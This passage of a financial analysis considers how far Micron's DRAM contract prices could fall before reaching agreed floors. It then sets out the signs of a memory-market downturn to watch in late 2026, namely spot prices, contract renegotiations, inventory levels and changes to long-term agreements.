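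The 20% fall in contract prices may be too small. The floor prices in Micron's agreements are probably around half the spring 2026 market price, which means many contract prices could fall by about 50% before reaching a floor. According to 鲍, a quarter of the contract revenue has no set price limits because Micron and the customer regularly renegotiate prices at market rates. The third column is therefore closer to what the agreements seem to guarantee, and its result is only slightly better than the result with no contracts.

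Even in the main case, Micron could afford to keep building. After operating expenses like those of the record quarter and tax at 15.5%, it would have about $16.6 billion left, more than the roughly $13.5 billion of capital spending planned for fiscal Q2 2027. Its rivals are also earning enough to keep building for a while. Makers with that much money have less need to cancel projects when prices first fall, so a glut could last longer.

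### Signs to watch

Micron's gross margin will be one of the last figures to show that the market has turned. In 2018, DRAM spot prices were already falling in the first half of the year, but contract prices did not fall until the last quarter. Micron's margin peaked in between, in the quarter that ended in August.

Spot prices should move first, because traders can cut them the same day. *Memory Spot Price Update*, by Read, described subdued trading in June 2026, when buyers resisted higher quotes and the price of mainstream DDR4 chips rose only 0.28%. *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs* (Han, 2026) reported a record for DDR5 modules in July, but that reading is already old because the market changes daily. A lasting fall in DDR5 prices would matter more than one in DDR4, an older type that makers are phasing out. A spot price below the contract price would be an even clearer warning.

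Contract prices were still rising in late 2026, though far more slowly than in the spring. TrendForce forecast increases of 10–15% a quarter for conventional DRAM. Forecasters expected this slowdown, so the warning sign for Micron's margin would be a quarter in which large cloud customers negotiated a price cut.

Customers' stocks usually build up before producers' do, because buyers with full warehouses stop ordering and chips then pile up at the producers. Phone and PC makers had been stockpiling in 2026, while producers had little to spare. Micron's inventory in May was worth about 18 weeks of production costs, as it had been the previous August, and much of it was probably unfinished chips. In September Murphy still called inventory "extremely tight". If Micron's inventory, measured in weeks, rose for two quarters while sales were flat, the company would probably be making more than it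 could sell.

The long-term contracts would change next, as customers asked to delay deliveries, buy less or lower the floor prices. Micron might not announce these requests, but they could show up as a fall in remaining performance obligations that deliveries did not explain, or as deposits returned before mid-2028, when most repayments are due to begin. As of September, customers had instead increased their commitments, two had extended their agreements by a year, and Micron was asking for higher prices in new talks.

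Micron's latest reported gross margin is 87.0%, and the figure for fiscal Q1 2027 is due later in December. Micron will also report how much DRAM and NAND selling prices changed, which will be more informative than the margin because HBM sales and start-up costs also affect the margin.
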